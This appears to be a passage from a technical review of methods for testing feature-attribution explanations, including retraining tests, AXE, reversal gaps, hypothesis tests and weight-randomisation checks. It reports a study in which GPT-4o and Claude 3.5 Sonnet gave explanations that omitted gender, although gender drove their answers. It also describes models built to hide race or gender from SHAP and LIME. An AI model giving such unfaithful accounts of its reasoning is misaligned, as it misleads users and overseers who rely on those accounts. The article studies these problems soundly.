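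This is a real finding about the original model, although the tester can't be sure the new model did as well as any model could. But it doesn't show which instances those were, or which of the removed features mattered. Accuracy can also drop sharply when the explainer never uses the model, as it did when Song and colleagues removed random blocks.

A good score is even weaker evidence of what the model used when the data contain the same information twice. Suppose the lender records each applicant's income from both the application form and tax records, and the two figures agree throughout the training data. The model uses only the figure from the form. An explainer that marks the tax figure as relevant will score as well as one that marks the form figure, because a new model can learn equally well from either. If this applicant's form contains a typing error, a letter based on the explainer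 that marked the tax figure will send the applicant to check the tax records instead of the form.

Cai and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model has learned and what the data contain. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will use every relevant feature, or use each one in proportion to the information it carries. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to choose replacement values for images, similarly notes that deletion tests measure one model, while ROAR measures a series of retrained models and is more informative about whether an explainer finds the key features of the dataset. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for comparing scores because it changes the model.

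For models that explicitly select features, Hooker and colleagues recommend hiding the ignored inputs before retraining, so that the new model can't start using them. That would work in the income example, but the lender would first have to know that the model ignores the tax figure. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* instead handles redundancy by recomputing relevance scores from the retrained model after each round of removal. But after the first round, those scores explain models that the lender didn't use to make its decision.

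### From a ranking to numbers and signs

Retraining tests use a relevance vector only to rank features. The hospital patient's vector for age, marker and walking was (−2, 3, 1). If the tester ranks features by absolute size, the order is marker, age, walking. The vector (2, 3, −1) gives the same order and therefore the same score, although its positive value for age wrongly indicates that the patient's age raised the risk.

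Ranking by signed value doesn't solve the problem. The order is then marker, walking, age, but (0.1, 90, 0.2) gives the same order, even though its numbers are far off and its sign for age is wrong. The order of features removed in the same step doesn't matter either. If an image has 50,000 pixels and the tester starts by removing 10%, shuffling the relevance values among the top 5,000 wouldn't change that step's result.

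The two explainers that did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, never return a negative number. They may be good at finding informative regions of a photograph, but their success is not evidence that an explainer can show a doctor whether a feature raised or lowered a patient's risk.

### SHAP on a language model's internal features

Besides retraining, researchers also validate explanations by correlating relevance values with measured effects, which likewise gives a figure for a whole dataset. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a list of features (32,768 in their case), most of them zero at any moment.

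Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to explain the classifiers' predictions. To check the SHAP values, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

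They first averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences and compared the averages with the measured effects for 116 features. The sizes had a correlation of 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the network, and both results remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, too small to distinguish from zero. The averages therefore weakly indicated how strongly a feature affected GPT-2 but did not reliably indicate the direction of its effect.

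Xie and Al-Moubayed then switched features off in each of 100 sentences and compared the effects with that sentence's own SHAP values and with the dataset averages. The table covers only features that were active in the sentence, since switching off an inactive feature does nothing.

| Classifier and comparison | Sentence's own SHAP values | SHAP values averaged over the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, size of effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
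| Linear, direction of effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Network, size of effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Network, direction of effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |

For the network, the averaged values were a better guide to size than a sentence's own values, but they tended to get the direction backwards. A sentence's own values did better on direction, but their correlation of 0.09 is too weak to rely on. These figures are averages over 100 sentences, and the advantage on direction held in 92% of them.

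The low correlations don't prove that SHAP was wrong, because it explained the classifiers while the interventions measured GPT-2. A correct explanation of a classifier can be a poor guide to the underlying language model. The study also covers only one task and one layer of a model far smaller than today's. But it shows that the correlation for a dataset can be positive even when explanations of individual sentences are close to useless.

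Pooling instances before computing a correlation can be even more misleading. Suppose one sentence has two features with relevances of 1 and 2 and measured effects of 2 and 1. A second sentence has relevances of 11 and 12 and effects of 12 and 11. The explainer gets the order wrong in both sentences, yet the correlation across all four pairs is 0.98, because both relevances and effects are larger in the second sentence. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

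*Walk the Talk?* (2025) avoids this by scoring each question separately. It tests the explanations that language models give in words by changing one concept in a question at a time and comparing that concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations cite it. Over 30 questions, GPT-4o scored 0.56 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62, where 1 is best. On one question, which described a man and a woman after a party and asked who had been acting calmly and reasonably, they scored −0.21 and −0.33. These two scores are very uncertain because the question had only four concepts to compare, but the main fault is clear without them. The genders of the two people affected both models' answers more than any other concept, yet neither model's explanations ever mentioned gender.

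### A good average record as evidence

The lender could object that a good retraining score should count as good evidence for the next applicant's explanation, just as a blood test that is right for 95% of patients gives good evidence about the next patient. Doctors rely on such tests without checking every result.

An explainer's average record is evidence about a single explanation. If we knew that 90% of its vectors were right, and knew nothing that set this applicant apart from the others, we should be 90% confident in the applicant's vector. It is therefore reasonable to trust an explainer with a good record more than one with a bad record.

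But retraining doesn't produce that kind of record. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* defines a test's sensitivity in the usual way, as the share of people with the disease who test positive. To calculate it, researchers must find out who has the disease by some other means, such as a biopsy. Nobody can count correct vectors like this, because there are no known correct vectors to compare them with. The new model's accuracy can't replace that count. In the switch example, accuracy was 95% when 90% of the vectors were correct, but it was 100% both for R, whose vectors were all correct, and for the explainer that always named N1, which had no correct vectors.

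Even a properly measured record may not hold for a different group of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where a disease is common will typically miss more cases when used where the disease is rarer, but raise fewer false alarms among healthy people. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons for such differences: many tests apply a cutoff to a continuous measurement, and the disease can be more severe in one population than in another.

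The lender has a similar problem. Suppose it refuses 10% of applications, and its explainer is right about every approval but wrong about half the refusals. The explainer is then right 95% of the time, but the lender sends letters only to refused applicants, and half of those letters give the wrong reasons.

### Separate scores for subgroups

One response is to score refusals separately, much as medical researchers already do with subgroups of patients. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein reported in 1978 that a test's accuracy could differ between such subgroups, and reporting guidelines now recommend stating how much it varies.

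Explanation quality also varies between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how closely explanations matched the model's behaviour on four tabular datasets. The match differed by up to 7% between subgroups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six explainers on three datasets and found that integrated gradients and SHAP were among those more likely to produce unequal explanations. Neither result comes from retraining, but both are good reasons for a lender to report more than a single overall score.

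Subgroup scores work well when the errors are concentrated in a group the tester thinks to examine. Suppose W's vectors all went to applicants from one region, whose applications were otherwise like everyone else's. Keep-and-retrain accuracy would be 50% for that region and 100% for the rest, and the lender would know not to send letters there. But scoring refusals separately can fail. If every refused applicant got W's vector and every approved applicant got R's, the new model could identify a refusal from the value of S and which feature remained beside it. This mask leakage would give both groups a score of 100%. If W's vectors are spread at random, every large subgroup will score about 95%, so dividing the data won't help.

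Small groups also make the scores unreliable. A tester needs about 1,100 instances in each group to distinguish an accuracy of 80% in one from 75% in the other, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection. Few lenders have 1,100 applicants who closely resemble the one with the letter. If the tester keeps dividing the group until only that applicant is left, the score becomes a single correct or incorrect prediction. In the R and W mixture, that prediction is correct for half the wrong vectors.

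### Staying close to the original model

Head-only tuning keeps the earlier layers frozen, so the network can't learn to detect features that those layers ignored. If they discard the tax figure, an explainer that marks it as relevant will no longer score well, which is a clear improvement on full retraining.

The protection is incomplete because the earlier layers may pass on information that the original last layer didn't use. If they pass on the tax figure and the original last layer gave it no weight, tuning can give it some. The explainer that marks the tax figure as relevant may then score well again.

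A lender could also measure how much tuning has changed the model. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), researchers fine-tuned an image network to handle missing patches. The probability it gave to the target class differed from the original network's by 0.049 on average. An average that small means the probability changed little for most images, but it would be the same if the probability didn't change at all for 95 images in 100 and changed by 0.98 for the other five. Two networks can also give the same probability while relying on different features.

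The lender can partly settle this by comparing the two models' outputs for this applicant. If the outputs differ widely, the tuned model is a poor guide to this refusal. If they match, the retraining score is still an average over everyone else's vectors. Even if the last layer adapted perfectly to the R and W mixture, accuracy would be 95%, and 50 of every 1,000 applicants would have a correct prediction and a wrong vector.

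## Checks that can be applied to one relevance vector

The applicant's expert can still test the relevance vector behind this one letter. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity each score a single vector, but they depend on how the model reacts to altered inputs. Other checks involve comparing the applicant with real people, reversing the ranking, running a significance test or randomizing the model's weights. Failing any of these checks usually proves something narrower than that the vector is wrong.

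### Recovering the output from the top features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for scoring an explanation:

- Local contextualization: the score should not always favour the same explanation for every instance.
- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for every model.
- On-manifold evaluation: it should not change when the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs.

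Grading every explanation of a linear model against the model's weights violates the first principle. Grading heat maps against a radiologist's outline violates the second, and deletion tests violate the third.

Their own method, AXE, needs only a dataset and the model's predictions for it:

1. Take the explanation's top n features, ranked by absolute size.
2. Find the k instances in the dataset that are closest to this one on those features alone.
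3. Check how many of these neighbours got the same prediction from the model.

If the top features determine the output, people who resemble the applicant on those features should get the same decision. Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that predicted diabetes for one patient. Four explainers gave different explanations for the prediction, and AXE scored each one using its top four features and the five nearest neighbours.

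| Explainer | Main features it reported | AXE score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Family history of diabetes first | 0.4 |
| LIME | Glucose and body mass index for, insulin against | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose and body mass index for, blood pressure against | 0.8 |
| SHAP | Glucose for, body mass index against | 1.0 |

The model also predicted diabetes for all five neighbours chosen using SHAP's top features, so SHAP scored 1.0. AXE ignores the signs of the relevance values, so SHAP would have scored the same with every sign reversed. The score therefore doesn't show whether body mass index counted for or against the diagnosis.

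The strength of a score as evidence also depends on how common the prediction is. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of applicants and a letter names features unrelated to its decisions. The five neighbours are then much like five random applicants, so an approved applicant has a 59% chance of a perfect score (0.9⁵) and a refused one has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵). A high score for a refusal is therefore good evidence that the named features predict refusals. A low score is harder to interpret. The model may have combined dozens of weak features, in which case no short list could recover its output, or the dataset may contain few people like this applicant, as in the audits that pool applicants' letters.

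A set of features can get a high AXE score even if the program did not read one of them. In the switch rule, when S, A and B all equal 1, every instance that matches on S and A has an output of 1, and so does every instance that matches on A and B. Both pairs score 1.0, although the program does not read B when S is 1. The pair S and B scores lower, because only half the instances that match on those two have an output of 1. Among single features, A and B score 0.75 each and S scores 0.5, so AXE ranks the unread feature B above the switch S.

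AXE avoids the mask leakage that distorts retraining tests because it compares all instances on the same features. The explainer that got perfect retraining scores by naming the returned feature and the noise feature N1 would name A and N1 here. If both are 1, the output is 1 for only 75% of the instances that match on them, so AXE scores the vector 0.75. Testers need to report this share, since a majority vote among the neighbours would still give the right output and hide the fault.

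AXE can also work on duplicated information, where retraining failed. In the earlier example, the model uses the income from the application form and ignores the matching tax figure, and AXE scores the two equally for most applicants. But if a typing error has given this applicant a very low income on the form, the neighbours with similar form figures will mostly be refused applicants, while those with similar tax figures will mostly be approved ones. AXE then gives a higher score to the form figure, which the model used.

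### Explanations altered to hide a protected attribute

Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 how a dishonest lender could build a model that decides by race or gender but whose SHAP and LIME explanations look harmless. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs. The lender can therefore make the model use race or gender on real applications and a harmless feature on inputs that look artificial, so that SHAP and LIME attribute its decisions to the harmless feature.

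Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from one credit dataset and two criminal justice datasets. For each, they wrote explanations by hand that put the protected attribute, a foil or some other feature first. AXE scored the explanations that put the protected attribute first above those that put a foil first for all ten models, with averages of 0.955 to 1.000 and 0.680 to 0.765 respectively. A score based on altering the top feature failed to do so for three of the ten, and one based on altering the remaining features failed for seven. Both of these scores use altered inputs, on which these models behave differently.

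This is strong evidence that AXE resists this particular attack on average. However, explanations that listed a foil still averaged about 0.7, so they must have scored well for many individual applicants. Each model also used only one feature. If a model used race and the letter listed a postcode that closely tracks race, the postcode could score almost as well as race.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the same results to the wider problem of whether explanations can distinguish models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. They argue that a good test should reward different explanations when the models' mechanisms differ, and the same explanation when two models differ only on unrealistic inputs. They criticise scores that compare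 only the order or signs of features, because these can't distinguish a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3 from one with weights 0.5 and 0.3.

AXE can't make that distinction from the explanation either, since it uses only the explanation's list of top features. If two models make identical predictions for everyone in the dataset, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, even if one model uses the form figure and the other the tax figure. Ignoring unrealistic inputs protects AXE from manipulation, but it also removes the evidence that would distinguish the two models.

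### Comparing a ranking with its reverse

A raw score for one vector is hard to interpret without knowing what other vectors would have scored. A deletion score of 0.6 might be close to the best possible for one patient and merely average for another. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose the quality gap estimate, which compares a vector with its own reversal:

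gap = score of the vector − score of the reversed vector

To reverse a vector, the tester gives the highest value to the feature that had the lowest, the second highest to the one that had the second lowest, and so on. The hospital patient's vector for age, marker and walking, (−2, 3, 1), becomes (3, −2, 1). If higher scores are better, a higher score for the original vector than for the reversed one suggests that the original ranking is better than average. Nearly equal scores suggest that the order hardly matters.

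Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this on two tables small enough that they could score every ranking, 3,628,800 for ten features and 362,880 for nine. They kept the top-ranked features, set the rest to zero and averaged the model's output as the number of kept features grew. Over all rankings, the gaps centred on zero. On the larger table, the gap put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the raw score. The usual alternative, subtracting the score of a random ranking, did as well only when they averaged more than six random rankings.

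The advantage varied on larger datasets. On ImageNet photographs, the gap's rank correlation with the raw score was 0.11 to 0.15 higher than with one random ranking for rankings of pixel blocks, but only 0.02 to 0.04 higher for rankings of single pixels. With a score known to give unstable results, the advantage was below 0.01.

These experiments test whether the gap preserves the raw score's order, not whether that order is right. The raw score already orders two vectors for the same instance, so the 15% of pairs that the gap reverses are errors. The gap is more useful for judging how much the ranking matters on a given instance. In the tests, an untrained network gave almost the same raw score to every ranking, which a tester could recognize from a small gap.

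Any bias in the underlying score also biases the gap. The table shows the same kind of score for the switch rule with all three features at 1, except that missing features are averaged out instead of set to zero.

| Ranking | Score | Score of the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | 0.750 | 0.813 | −0.063 |
| A, S, B | 0.813 | 0.688 | 0.125 |
| A, B, S | 0.813 | 0.625 | 0.188 |

The first ranking lists the features in the order the program uses them, but it scores worse than its reverse, which starts with the feature the program doesn't read. A negative gap therefore means only that the reversed order does better on the chosen score.

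### Testing a feature against chance

Neither AXE nor the quality gap gives the probability that an irrelevant feature would look important by chance. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) uses a hypothesis test to address this. The test repeatedly replaces a feature with values that are plausible given the rest of the instance, and records the model's output each time. The null hypothesis is that the original output is no higher than these replacements would typically produce.

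They can't simply test whether the output depends on the feature at all. A neural network is a fixed formula, and almost any change to an input shifts its output slightly, so such a test would flag everything. Their test flags a feature only if the original output is unusually high compared with the K replacements:

p = (1 + number of replacements with an output at least as high) / (K + 1)

Suppose an applicant's risk score is 0.9, and only one of 99 plausible replacements for income gives a score that high. The p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. If income had no effect beyond chance, a p-value this low would occur at most 2% of the time.

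Testing many features creates false alarms. With 100 irrelevant features and a 5% cutoff, about five would look important. Burns and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported features to a chosen level α:

1. Sort the N p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the last position i at which the p-value is at most α × i/N.
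3. Report every feature up to that position.

With five features, an α of 10% and p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, the cutoffs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the tester reports the first three features. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways. It limits the average share of false positives among reported features, so one applicant's list could still be entirely wrong.

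The full test can require many runs of the model. If only one of 1,000 features matters, detecting it at this α requires a p-value of 0.0001 or lower, which takes 9,999 replacements per feature and about ten million runs in total. Burns and colleagues also offer a faster version with one replacement per feature. Replacing an irrelevant feature should raise the output as often as it lowers it, so the number of large rises indicates how many of the large falls are due to chance.

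On artificial data with a target false discovery rate of 20%, the full test's rate stayed below 14% and the fast test's rate reached 21.2% at worst. But on one model with correlated features, the full test found none of the important features, so a feature it doesn't flag may still be important.

On 50 photographs, the fast test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches, but a 20% target for false discoveries guarantees nothing there. When patches may depend on one another, Burns and colleagues multiply the target by the largest number of patches in any photograph to get the guaranteed limit. With 222 patches across 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so the limit is at least 100%.

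The replacements can also mislead. In one photograph, the network gave "airship" a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship lowered this to 0.052, as expected, but replacing an empty patch of sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test selected the sky too. The patch generated to replace the sky was unrealistic. Burns and colleagues note that users can at least see this by looking at the replacement, which they can't do with a relevance score alone.

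A larger problem for tables is that a feature with a common value can never get a low p-value. In the switch rule, replacing A with a coin flip leaves the output at 1 about half the time, so A's p-value is about 0.5, even though the program returns A's value. If A were 1 in only 1% of cases, the p-value would be about 0.01, although the program would use A in the same way.

Burns and colleagues hold all the other features fixed, so their test can also miss duplicated information. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) let the tester choose which other features to hold fixed. The null hypothesis is that also fixing the feature of interest at its actual value doesn't change the distribution of outputs. The p-value has the same form as before, and they prove that with a 5% cutoff, the test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

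They also link these tests to Shapley values. For a feature with Shapley value φ, a p-value that combines the tests over all choices of fixed features is, on average, at most

2 × (1 − φ × K/(K + 1))

With many replacements, φ must be about 0.975 before this limit falls to 5%. At 0.5 the limit is 1, which says nothing.

Teneggi and colleagues test a network that finds a certain type of infected cell in images of blood. They divide each image into quarters and run eight tests per quarter, one for each choice of which other quarters to keep. When only one quarter contains an infected cell, its Shapley value is about 1 and all eight of its tests reject the null hypothesis. When two quarters contain infected cells, each has a Shapley value of about 0.5, and only the four tests that hide the other infected quarter reject the null hypothesis. Using only the test that keeps all the other quarters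 would miss both infected quarters, because either one is enough for the diagnosis.

So the tests can show that a feature matters even when its Shapley value is too low to show it. But one feature among 20 has 524,288 possible tests, and a tester who tries many and reports only the significant ones brings back the false alarms that the correction was meant to prevent. The tests also don't use the numbers in the relevance vector, so they can confirm that a feature named in a letter matters, but not that its relevance should be 3 instead of 1. The same is true of the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues compared with explanations.

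### Scrambling the model's weights

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. They run the explainer again on the same image and compare the new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they compare the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the true labels.

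Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the layer-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomised, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector. For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. The signed ranking of pixels stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the absolute values still outlined the bird in the photograph.

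The lender could run this check on one application. It would be a serious warning if the letter's reasons stayed the same with random weights. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. An explainer that reversed every sign, for instance, would pass whenever the original did, because reversing both vectors leaves their similarity unchanged.

Later work by Yona and Greenfeld (2021), *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputes how much a failure proves. They point out that a handwritten digit is often the only thing in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, so correct maps for the random and trained networks can look alike. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined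 the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed. They still agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that a check nearly every explainer can pass is too weak to choose between explainers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The first is that noisy maps score well. A method scores well when its maps differ before and after the weights are scrambled, and two maps of random numbers differ almost as much as any maps can. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain their good results. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the change in output, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, although it ranks below them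 in the weight check.

Their second objection is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a scrambled layer, so even the output may change little.

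Scrambling every layer avoids much of the second objection, but not the problem that Yona and Greenfeld describe. The clearest failure is therefore a map that stays the same when the two networks demonstrably respond to different parts of the image. Most other failures are reasons to investigate the explainer, not to reject it. Eiras-Franco and colleagues class such checks as tests of the explanation method rather than of the particular explanation, and a method can pass them and still give a wrong vector for this applicant.

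### Stability and agreement

Testers sometimes also check stability, meaning whether similar instances get similar vectors. But stability doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model. An explainer that gave every applicant the same vector would be perfectly stable, and guided backpropagation was most stable where Adebayo and colleagues had erased everything the network had learned.

An unstable vector may also be correct. Under the switch rule, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly when S changes. Likewise, a lender's model with a sharp cutoff could refuse two nearly identical applicants for quite different reasons.

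Running the same explainer twice on the same application is a better test. SHAP and LIME often rely on random samples, and if two runs with the same settings give income relevances of 3 and −1, at least one of them is badly wrong. This test detects only sampling error, so an explainer that makes the same mistake on every run can still pass.

Agreement between different explainers would be strong evidence that they are right if their errors were independent. Suppose two explainers each name the right top feature for 70% of applicants. If their errors are independent, and they name the same wrong feature in a tenth of the cases where both are wrong, a feature that both name is right 98% of the time. If the second explainer instead repeats the first for 80% of applicants and is independent of it for the rest, the figure is 73%.

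Many explainers share errors. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Ancona that, for a common type of network under certain conditions, two well-known explainers give exactly the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. In those cases, agreement among the three methods is no stronger evidence than the result of one. Rawal and colleagues show that LIME, SHAP and plain gradients can all be described as fitting a linear function to the model's outputs at artificial points around the instance, with different choices of points. If the model behaves oddly on artificial inputs, all three may give misleading results.

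Disagreement doesn't prove error either, because two different vectors can each be correct by their own definition, as with the switch rule. If two explainers give the applicant different reasons, the expert should first check what each one compares the application with and what its numbers are supposed to measure. If both of these match, at least one of the vectors must be wrong.
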